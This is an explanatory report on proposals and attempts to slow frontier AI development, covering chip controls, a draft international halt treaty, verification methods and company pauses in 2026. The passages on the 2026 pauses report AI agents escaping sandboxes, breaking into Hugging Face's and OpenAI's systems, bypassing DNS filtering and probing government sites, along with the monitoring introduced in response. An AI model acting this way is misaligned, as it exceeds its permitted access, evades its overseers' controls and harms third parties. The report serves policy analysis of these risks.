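In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model. Within about a week, someone with approved access had leaked them online, where anyone could download them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report on deliberate theft, lists 38 ways an attacker might steal a model's weights and concludes that companies would need to invest much more in security to hold off the most capable states.

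In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip sales worldwide and required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule, shortly before companies had to comply. The licence requirement would not have prevented theft of the weights, but the rule also set security conditions for companies that kept them abroad.

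Chip controls still have some value after a state steals a frontier model, because the state needs chips to run it. A state with a tenth of the world's computing power could run far fewer copies than the United States could. This limits uses that need many copies, such as automating a large research programme, much more than it limits a single cyberattack, which might need only a few rented machines. The stolen model will also start to fall behind as newer ones are developed, unless the state can steal those too.

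### Did the controls lead officials to overrate their lead?

The clearest official misjudgement on record concerns Huawei. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch's later estimate is four times as high, though the two figures may not count the same thing, because many of Huawei's chips contained parts it had stockpiled or smuggled from abroad. Despite his low estimate, Kessler also warned Congress against "a false sense of security", since China was catching up quickly.

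In the same week, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, played down the danger of smuggling, saying that AI servers are enormous racks and that an inspector could easily check whether they were where they should be. Nvidia's failed count at Megaspeed came a few months later. Sacks's confidence resembles the complacency that the lulling argument predicts, but he was defending looser export rules, not relying on strict ones. He also did not overrate the American lead in models, which he put at three to six months, less than the average that Epoch has measured.

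Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary who introduced the first chip controls, told the Wall Street Journal in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and that American investment mattered more. A month later DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, and Trump called the release a wake-up call. Many investors had clearly overrated the American lead. It is harder to say whether the controls led them to do so, since they might have been just as surprised without them.

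The argument that containment breeds complacency has more support in how long officials left known gaps open. Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad for four years after the first chip rule. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) recounts that he admitted to Congress in December 2026 that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At the Senate hearing that followed, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

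False confidence is one possible explanation, but lobbying by chipmakers and the government's wish for a trade deal with China would have had the same result. A Republican senator has demanded the letters in which the Commerce Department told Nvidia what it knew about Megaspeed. If the letters show that officials believed the controls were working, they would be the best evidence yet that the controls made officials complacent. If officials knew about the diversion and kept approving sales, the controls failed for a different reason, and more vigilance would not have helped.

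## Design studies of an international halt and of detecting violations

Chip export controls restrict countries that have not agreed to them, so enforcement officials can rarely inspect activity there. Members of an international halt would open their data centres to each other's inspectors. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Their halt would last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

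### The terms of the MIRI agreement

The draft sets its limits in training compute, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

| Arithmetic operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Over 10²³, if the run adds to a model older than the agreement | Banned |

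These limits are low. GPT-4 took about 21 times as much compute as the draft would allow, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit. People could keep using those models, since nobody can recall the open-weight ones, but the 10²³ rule would stop developers from greatly improving them.

To enforce the limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Members would declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) and keep it in a building that inspectors can enter. Large data centres could stay where they are and go on running existing models. Owners of small clusters would move their chips to a larger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

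| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target date for registering all larger clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For most cluster sizes, the target date falls close to the day a cluster could finish a banned run. The treaty text is stricter and gives members 120 days to consolidate every cluster above 16 chips. That deadline looks unrealistic, since the appendix with this schedule allows two years for the smallest clusters.

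Better algorithms would gradually weaken the compute limits, so the draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in some organisations.

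Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because frontier development depends most on a small number of people. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge. A ban on funding and publishing the research would probably deter most of them, since researchers generally want to keep their jobs and obey the law. The ban would do much less to stop a government's secret laboratory.

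The United States and China would govern the agreement through a council that acts only when both agree. A country that suspects a secret site can request a challenge inspection, and if the council approves, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Either power could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would arouse suspicion, and the other power could still use spies and satellites, but it would not find out what was in the building.

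Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Members could impose sanctions and, if they had credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The draft commits members not to treat a justified attack of this kind as aggression. But a country outside the agreement would have made no such promise, and if it had nuclear weapons, fear of retaliation might stop anyone from enforcing the halt.

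Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the political will for such a treaty and sketch a gradual route to it. The United States and China would first make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. They would then exchange annual confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems and warn each other before large training runs. Negotiations over binding limits would come later, along with trials of the inspection methods. The early steps require little and could reduce misunderstandings even if the later ones never happened. But a gradual route takes time, and Scher and colleagues warn that a halt gets harder to enforce the longer governments wait, because chips spread and states may start to build secret facilities.

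They believe the agreement would have worked technically if governments had adopted it in 2025. They also list what could defeat it, including a country outside the agreement, a secret state project inside it, and a discovery that greatly reduces the need for compute. A halt could also come too late, after developers had built models that were dangerous to run. The draft concentrates on stopping new training, because the models of August 2025 did not clearly seem able to do much of the research needed for superintelligence. If existing models could do that research, inspectors would have to monitor how people use them, which would be more invasive and perhaps impossible.

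This assumption has quickly become outdated. *AI breakout time*, an essay from September 2026, argues that GPT-6 will drastically speed up the development of AI that can improve itself without human help. If that is right, a treaty signed now would need stricter monitoring than MIRI's researchers proposed a year ago.

### How inspectors would check

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the work of detecting violations into tracking new chips, monitoring chips in declared buildings, and finding chips that nobody has declared. They examined eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus mostly on declared buildings. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first.

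New chips are relatively easy to count because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory they use. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and delivery until a declared data centre installs it. If tracking broke down, governments could stop production at a handful of sites. The tracking scheme would require China to open its own, smaller chip industry to inspection.

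In declared buildings, inspectors could start with simple methods such as counting the chips, installing tamper-proof cameras, and measuring how much electricity and network capacity the chips use. They could also keep accounts of computing time. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a banned run takes about 11,700 chip-days, equivalent to 11,700 H100s working for one day. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has 30,000 chip-days in a month, so inspectors would have to account for 61 per cent of them to rule out a banned run. With 100,000 H100s, the share rises to 99.6 per cent. If inspectors couldn't account for enough chip-days, they could have the chips switched off.

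AI Frontiers argues that inspectors working alongside staff could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. That seems plausible for buildings the inspectors can enter. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more cautious about the technology because they find that most verification methods need years of research, though physical access can often substitute for these methods.

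| Method | Readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Usable now | Every country that makes AI chips has to take part |
| Satellite images of large data centres | Usable now | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Inspectors and cameras in declared buildings | Usable now | Owners fear for their secrets |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable now | Somebody has to be willing to talk |
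| Slower connections between groups of chips, which allow use but hinder training | Needs small changes to existing technology | Better methods might train over slow connections |
| Rerunning part of a declared job to check the owner's account | Needs development | Both sides have to trust the computers that do the checking |
| Chips that report their own location or use | Two to five years for strong versions, on a 2024 estimate | Owners might tamper with them |

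Finding undeclared chips is harder. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, largely because their cooling equipment is distinctive. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether clusters of 1,000 chips can be found, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

Sales records help fill the gap. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments, which have legal powers and spies, should do better. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips or more have no known owner, and chips smuggled into China would make a complete count even harder.

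Whistleblowers could reveal violations that instruments miss. The MIRI draft would protect them from retaliation, cancel secrecy agreements that forbid them to report violations, and offer asylum to them and their families. A large secret project needs researchers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might report it out of fear of superintelligence. Smaller projects employ fewer people, so they are probably less likely to be reported.

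Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the size of building that satellites can find, and Scher and colleagues give a schedule for registering clusters, but none of this work estimates the chance of catching a secret project or how long it would take. That is a serious gap, because a government deciding whether to trust the agreement would want to know whether its rival's project would be discovered in six months or six years.

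### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party that breaks an agreement would need to reach the forbidden capability. It determines how long the others have to notice and respond. *AI breakout time* proposes using this measure to set the limits of an AI pause, much like the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb.

Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ operations to train with today's methods, though nobody knows the real figure. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, training would take 3.2 years on 10,000 H100s, about four months on 100,000, and 12 days on a million. To keep breakout time above two years, inspectors would have to prevent anyone from gathering more than about 16,000 undeclared H100s. A cluster that size is large enough for satellites to find reliably, so the target looks achievable in this example.

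A violator could also start from a permitted model. If nine-tenths of the work had already gone into that model, 10,000 chips would be enough to finish the rest in four months. A harmless permitted model can therefore still make the agreement unsafe by reducing the work that remains.

Breakout time also affects the odds of detection. If intelligence agencies had a 50 per cent chance of finding a project in any one year, they would have an 89 per cent chance of finding a 3.2-year project before it finished, but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a four-month one. In practice, the faster project would be much easier to see because it needs ten times as many chips. An agreement can therefore survive imperfect inspection as long as secret projects have to be either slow or easy to see.

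A government that expelled the inspectors could train openly in its declared data centres, and with a million H100s it could finish the training run in this example in 12 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that decommissioning the chips and the supply chain might extend breakout time to a decade or more, but people would lose the benefits of existing AI. They prefer to keep the chips and rely on the threat of retaliation. They also suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or make chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences, but the draft doesn't require either.

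*AI breakout time* recommends a target of two to three years, so that even a badly mistaken estimate would probably leave one year to react. The permitted level could go down as well as up. For example, if somebody leaked a better training method, the authority in charge could order companies to delete their strongest models.

The target would be hard to meet, even by the essay's own estimates. Its author thinks fully self-improving AI is one to two years away at the current pace, and that open-weight models are six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. Deleting all the leading closed models would therefore leave developers 18 to 32 months away from self-improving AI, because the open models would still be in circulation. Only tight limits on chips and research could then secure the target.

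### Better algorithms, scattered training and AI that needs little compute

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use. In the earlier example, a dangerous system needs 10²⁷ operations and the treaty allows 10²⁴, which leaves a thousandfold margin. At the historical rate, better algorithms would use up that margin in 6.3 years. If the restrictions on research slowed the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the margin would last 17 years.

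Steady progress in algorithms therefore shortens an agreement's useful life but doesn't defeat it at once. A sudden advance is more dangerous because it comes with little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. Two more discoveries of that size would shrink the thousandfold margin to about twentyfold.

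The treaty's technical body could respond by lowering the limits. Its head could lower them immediately for 30 days, after which both the United States and China would have to agree to the change. But lower limits are harder to enforce, because smaller clusters then become dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten find that inspectors could still monitor declared buildings and track new chips, though at greater cost. The search for hidden chips, they find, would become intractable.

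That search may matter less with time. If inspectors track every new chip, the only hidden ones are those that existed when the agreement began, and AI chips typically last only a few years. The danger from these hidden chips falls if they wear out faster than algorithms improve. At the historical rate, algorithms would probably improve faster than the chips wear out, which is another reason the treaty depends so heavily on restricting research.

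Scher and Thiergart warn that several modest data centres, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, might together carry out a large training run. This would defeat an agreement that relied on satellites to find enormous buildings. It would do less damage to one that counted chips, because the chips would still come from the same few factories. They therefore recommend prioritising chip tracking over searching for secret data centres.

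The MIRI draft's 16-chip threshold and its ban on research into scattered training are partly meant to address this problem. But they would require inspectors to register and monitor far more sites. If scattered training became nearly as efficient as training in one place, the agreement would last only as long as its count of small clusters stayed reliable.

A new kind of AI that needed little compute could defeat the agreement. Scher and colleagues say their plan is "not robust" to the success of such methods. A few researchers with ordinary computers might be able to develop them, so chip tracking and satellites would not help. The draft would allow the technical body to restrict other approaches to AI if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, but enforcing this would depend almost entirely on informants and researchers' own restraint.

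Nobody knows how likely such a discovery is. People learn from far less data than today's models, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist, but not that anyone will find them soon. The discovery would also be dangerous without a treaty, and a treaty makes matters worse only if it pushes researchers towards low-compute methods they would otherwise have ignored. This is why Scher and colleagues define AI broadly instead of restricting only the current approach.

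### Slowing countries that refuse to join

According to the infeasibility argument, one holdout is enough to defeat a halt. Supporters of a partial coalition reply that a holdout still needs chips, and that a few countries control the means of making them. If those countries stopped supplying outsiders, a holdout could not continue developing AI at its old pace.

China's membership in a halt would matter more than that of most other countries combined. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but the halt wasn't enforced elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Denying chips to countries outside the agreement could extend that time, since they would start with fewer chips and struggle to replace them.

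*America First*, a 2026 essay, considers whether the United States could slow AI development alone. It argues that only one country can currently produce a frontier model, and that the need for global coordination rests on the assumption that China would otherwise overtake the United States. Whether China would do so depends on how much its developers would slow down with fewer American advances to copy, which nobody has measured.

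Critics doubt that the coalition could hold together or control everyone else. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that restraint depends on trust, which the United States and China lack. It accepts nuclear arms control as a model for agreeing on limits and communicating in a crisis, but not for enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten's findings are more hopeful but don't address this criticism, because their study covers only what is technically possible and leaves out law, commerce and national sovereignty.

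China's own chip industry is another weak point. If China joined, inspectors could count its output and the coalition would control nearly all the world's supply. If it stayed out, its factories would supply a small but growing stock of chips that the coalition could not count. A coalition without China can slow outsiders, but it can't sustain a halt for decades.

### How an agreement would end

Governments may hesitate to join a halt if they can't see how it would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None of them states the conditions under which the whole treaty would end, and they mostly say how a single country can leave.

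The ideal condition would measure whether AI had become safe to develop and would be easy to verify, but these aims conflict. Everyone can check whether a date has passed, though this doesn't show whether AI is safe. A panel of experts could judge safety directly, but governments might disagree with the panel, and companies with billions of dollars at stake would try to influence it. Finke ranks accuracy first and respect for national sovereignty second, ahead of ease of verification and precedent.

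Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development. The organisation would raise the compute limit in steps as developers met those conditions. A simple expiry date would be worse because companies could spend the whole period preparing for a sudden expansion. The drawback of the plan is that countries would join without knowing what the conditions will be.

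The MIRI draft sets no end date for the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it after researchers have been solving alignment problems successfully for years, experts agree that the methods work on superintelligence, and governments have strong protection against misuse. Since the council acts only by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place after the other thought it was safe to lift. If the halt instead had a fixed term and needed a unanimous vote to continue, either country could end it by refusing to renew it.

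A country might also want to leave early. Finke recommends four months' notice, so that members could respond if an outsider suddenly caught up. He based this on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its AI chips under supervision. That would protect the remaining members if the country complied, but a government leaving to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep its chips, so the rule would still depend on the threat of force.

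### Proposals for a deal between the United States and China

In September 2026, concerns about catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for an upcoming meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the two countries to use the meeting to start giving AI control time to catch up with AI's abilities.

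In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently behind the United States. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get an agreement that binds both countries.

Chip controls are one way the United States could slow China's AI development. The threat would work only if China believed that the United States could slow it down and would stop the pressure once China agreed to a deal. The United States has tightened and loosened its chip rules several times since 2022, which gives China reason to doubt both. A credible threat could also backfire by persuading China to invest more in its own chips before any talks began.

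The MIRI draft has this problem too, although it gives both countries equal votes. It bans new large training runs but lets owners keep using existing models, the best of which are American, so China would be agreeing to stay behind for as long as the halt lasted. Negotiators could let Chinese companies catch up first, but then Washington would have to accept its rival training larger models while American companies paused. Deleting the strongest American models would also narrow the gap, and *AI breakout time* recommends it for safety reasons, but it would be the hardest concession to get from companies that have spent billions of dollars building them.

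## Company pauses, safety pledges and partial laws in practice

Without a treaty, limits on AI development have so far come from companies' own decisions and from laws that cover part of their work. Companies have mostly refused long pauses, but in 2026 a few took short ones after their own models broke into other people's computers.

### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use that time to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't stop quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

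No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he complained that the letter lacked technical detail. In May Google said it was training Gemini, its next large model. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July and released its first model in November.

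This supports the claim that companies won't stop voluntarily, but it is weak evidence about enforced limits. Nobody could check compliance, and a company that stopped would have lost ground to those that carried on. The letter may still have helped to put AI on the political agenda. Seven companies gave the White House voluntary safety commitments that July, and in October President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs. ChatGPT's sudden popularity would probably have drawn politicians' attention anyway.

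Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The letter asked Anthropic, among others, to stop, so he has a reason to remember it this way. His point also doesn't apply to the letter's other purpose of giving governments time to write rules.

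### The calls to slow down in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the deal. Days earlier, it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products as dangerously good.

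The idea became more urgent the following month. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned down when the models escaped the isolated computers meant to hold them. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

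On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By September nearly 1,400 had signed. They asked for the ability to slow down, a smaller request than the one made in 2023. IFP found the evidence for the letter's reasoning uneven. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to do all of their AI research by 2028, while a simple forecast by the evaluation group METR puts the automation of 99 per cent of AI research tasks at 2032. As of August, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in AI's general abilities.

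OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in early September that laboratories might need to slow down as research became more automated and monitoring less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). In his essay a few days later, Amodei argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet.

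Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented this. The last step is to seek coordination with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

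Altman and Musk responded favourably, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has also supported managing the pace. Leicht and Singer (2026) point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that, despite this agreement in principle, the companies had not settled whether to limit their models' abilities, the computing power they use for research, or something else. The tools for checking compliance were also immature.

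At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The proposal includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government powers to control the pace of frontier development, including by blocking risky training. Under the speed limit, developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

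A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four such generations a year, even if training took no time. If a generation now takes six months, the wait makes it at most one and a half times as long. If automated research cut the six months to one, the same wait would make each generation four times as long. The rule would therefore slow development most in the situation Amodei fears most. Much would depend on how regulators defined "much stronger", since a company could try to avoid the wait by advancing in many small steps.

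### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI slowed its AI development before Amodei asked anyone to. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, the company said on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and that it was pausing some work and slowing the model's development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, gives both Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for the slowdown. For two weeks, the company paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success. It used the time to secure its research computers, expand its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and work on alignment.

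The second pause was broader. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper, attributes it to an incident on 20 September. An agent in training, tasked with finding information, tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then contacted a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

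OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and using them with outside tools, according to *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026). ChatGPT and the company's paid service for developers kept running. OpenAI announced the halt on 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the announcement came within hours of a disclosure that OpenAI was reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal government websites. Training resumed on 1 October.

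| Company and date | What stopped | Duration | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Security of research computers, monitoring, alignment research |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Closing the DNS gap in two places, drafting rules for future training runs |
| Anthropic, reported in September 2026 | Non-essential training | Unclear | Moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work |

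Anthropic acted after its own models escaped from test environments and reached real companies' servers. It also froze the settings for some of its reinforcement learning. The companies did not stop together, and both kept selling their existing models. On 29 September, while its training was still halted, OpenAI announced a new personal assistant and a range of other products.

The pauses were too short to change the race much. Even if OpenAI had made no progress for 25 days, a Chinese rival seven months behind would have closed only about an eighth of the gap at its usual pace. The pauses were also far shorter than the year or two Amodei wants. Their value was in giving OpenAI time to make repairs. August's security work did not prevent September's escape, though the monitoring caught it quickly. The training run involved had already penalised this kind of escape. OpenAI abandoned it and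 planned a new one with more measures to keep agents on task.

The company has since made some of the changes permanent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and frontier training that runs without live internet access. Two weeks were evidently enough to fix some known faults, but that is no reason to think a company could solve, in the same time, the harder problem of training models to stay within their limits without external controls.

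### A lawsuit and objections from Washington and Beijing

If only one laboratory stops, its rivals can overtake it without becoming safer. A report summarised by Fudan University therefore recommends a conditional pause in which leading laboratories in several countries stop together and check on each other. But competitors who jointly decide to slow their products can look like a cartel.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's call became public, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the successor to Musk's xAI). They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, but Altman had said that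 safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the experts questioned for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The suit doesn't show that coordination is illegal, but the joint restraint that would do the most good carries legal risk. A company can pause without consulting anyone. A law that limited every developer would largely remove the legal risk, because companies would be obeying a government instead of making a deal with each other.

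President Trump's administration has not wanted such a law. Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that people wanted to stop its progress because it was leading China. David Sacks, his AI adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that established companies write rules that they can afford to follow and smaller competitors cannot. Anthropic could indeed pay for evaluators, audits and risk reports more easily than a new company could. But a rule can favour Anthropic and still reduce the danger.

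Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Amodei for a similar reason but reaches the opposite conclusion. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked for the race to slow down. Karpf sees this as a reason for governments to take the decision about pace away from the industry, since unregulated competition for customers and investors is likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

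Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. OpenAI was at least partly sympathetic. On the same day as Amodei's plan, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

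China's foreign ministry dismissed the September calls as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer think this response partly reflected China's fierce opposition to any American attempt to hold back its economy. They think its position could change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers, and the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. These measures are much less than an agreement to slow down, though they resemble the first stage of some treaty proposals.

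### Would slowing American companies also slow China?

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, thinks the US can slow down without waiting for China to do the same. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that a US slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American models to distil or steal, and weaker algorithms to steal.

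Suppose a fraction *c* of Chinese progress depends on American progress, and American companies slow to a fraction *g* of their old pace. If the two countries progressed equally fast before, and the copied part slows in proportion, a lead of *L* months lasts

*L* / ((1 − *c*)(1 − *g*)) months

At half speed, American developers would lose a seven-month lead in 14 months if Chinese developers copied nothing, or in 28 months if half of Chinese progress came from copying.

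The second figure is probably too hopeful, because a Chinese company seven months behind can copy seven months of American advances, whatever American companies do next. It might therefore keep its full speed for the 14 months it would take to draw level, then slow down because it had nothing left to copy. If so, the argument is a good reason to doubt that China would race far ahead, but a weaker reason to think that America would keep its lead.

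Lifland and colleagues propose several options for a slowdown, starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Another would require companies to use perhaps 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety work, and to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety work. This would leave little computing power for building stronger models. But it could give Chinese developers more published research and more model answers to distil into their own models, so the requirement would work best alongside tighter checks on who the customers are.

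A third option would let companies automate their research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. Chinese models have lagged American ones by about seven months on average, counting from the American models' release. American researchers would then work with tools not much better than those their Chinese rivals already had, but would have far more chips to run them on.

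Amodei relies more on chip export controls. He wants to keep them in place while American companies slow down, and he supports three bills to tighten them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The case for slowing down first is much stronger if the controls work, because a country short of chips would find it harder to replace copied advances with its own research.

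### Safety frameworks and the fear of false reassurance

AI companies were promising to stop at a dangerous point before the calls of 2026. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that defined levels of danger for its models and the protections each level required. The company promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for the protections it had in place. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

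Critics thought the promises would reassure governments without doing much to protect anyone. Siméon Campos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that Anthropic's policy fell short of risk management in other industries. The company had not said how much risk it would accept, and he worried that the policy's name would mislead policymakers into thinking the risks were under control.

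Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that a promise to stop if specified evidence appeared was easier to get than an immediate pause, and could become the basis for regulation. Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that he thought voluntary policies made effective regulation more likely, and would have serious reservations about them if he thought they made it less likely. He also said that a well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk further.

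Companies weakened some promises as competition grew. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped its central pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic argued that one company stopping would not help if its competitors raced ahead. Amodei now writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed AI could not be built safely, but this leaves the decision to the company's own judgement at the time.

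OpenAI's treatment of Astra is a more favourable example. Its *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, announced that Astra was the first model the company had placed at the "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework contributed to a slowdown, but OpenAI judged for itself when the safeguards were good enough, and less than four weeks passed between its first warning and its plans for a release.

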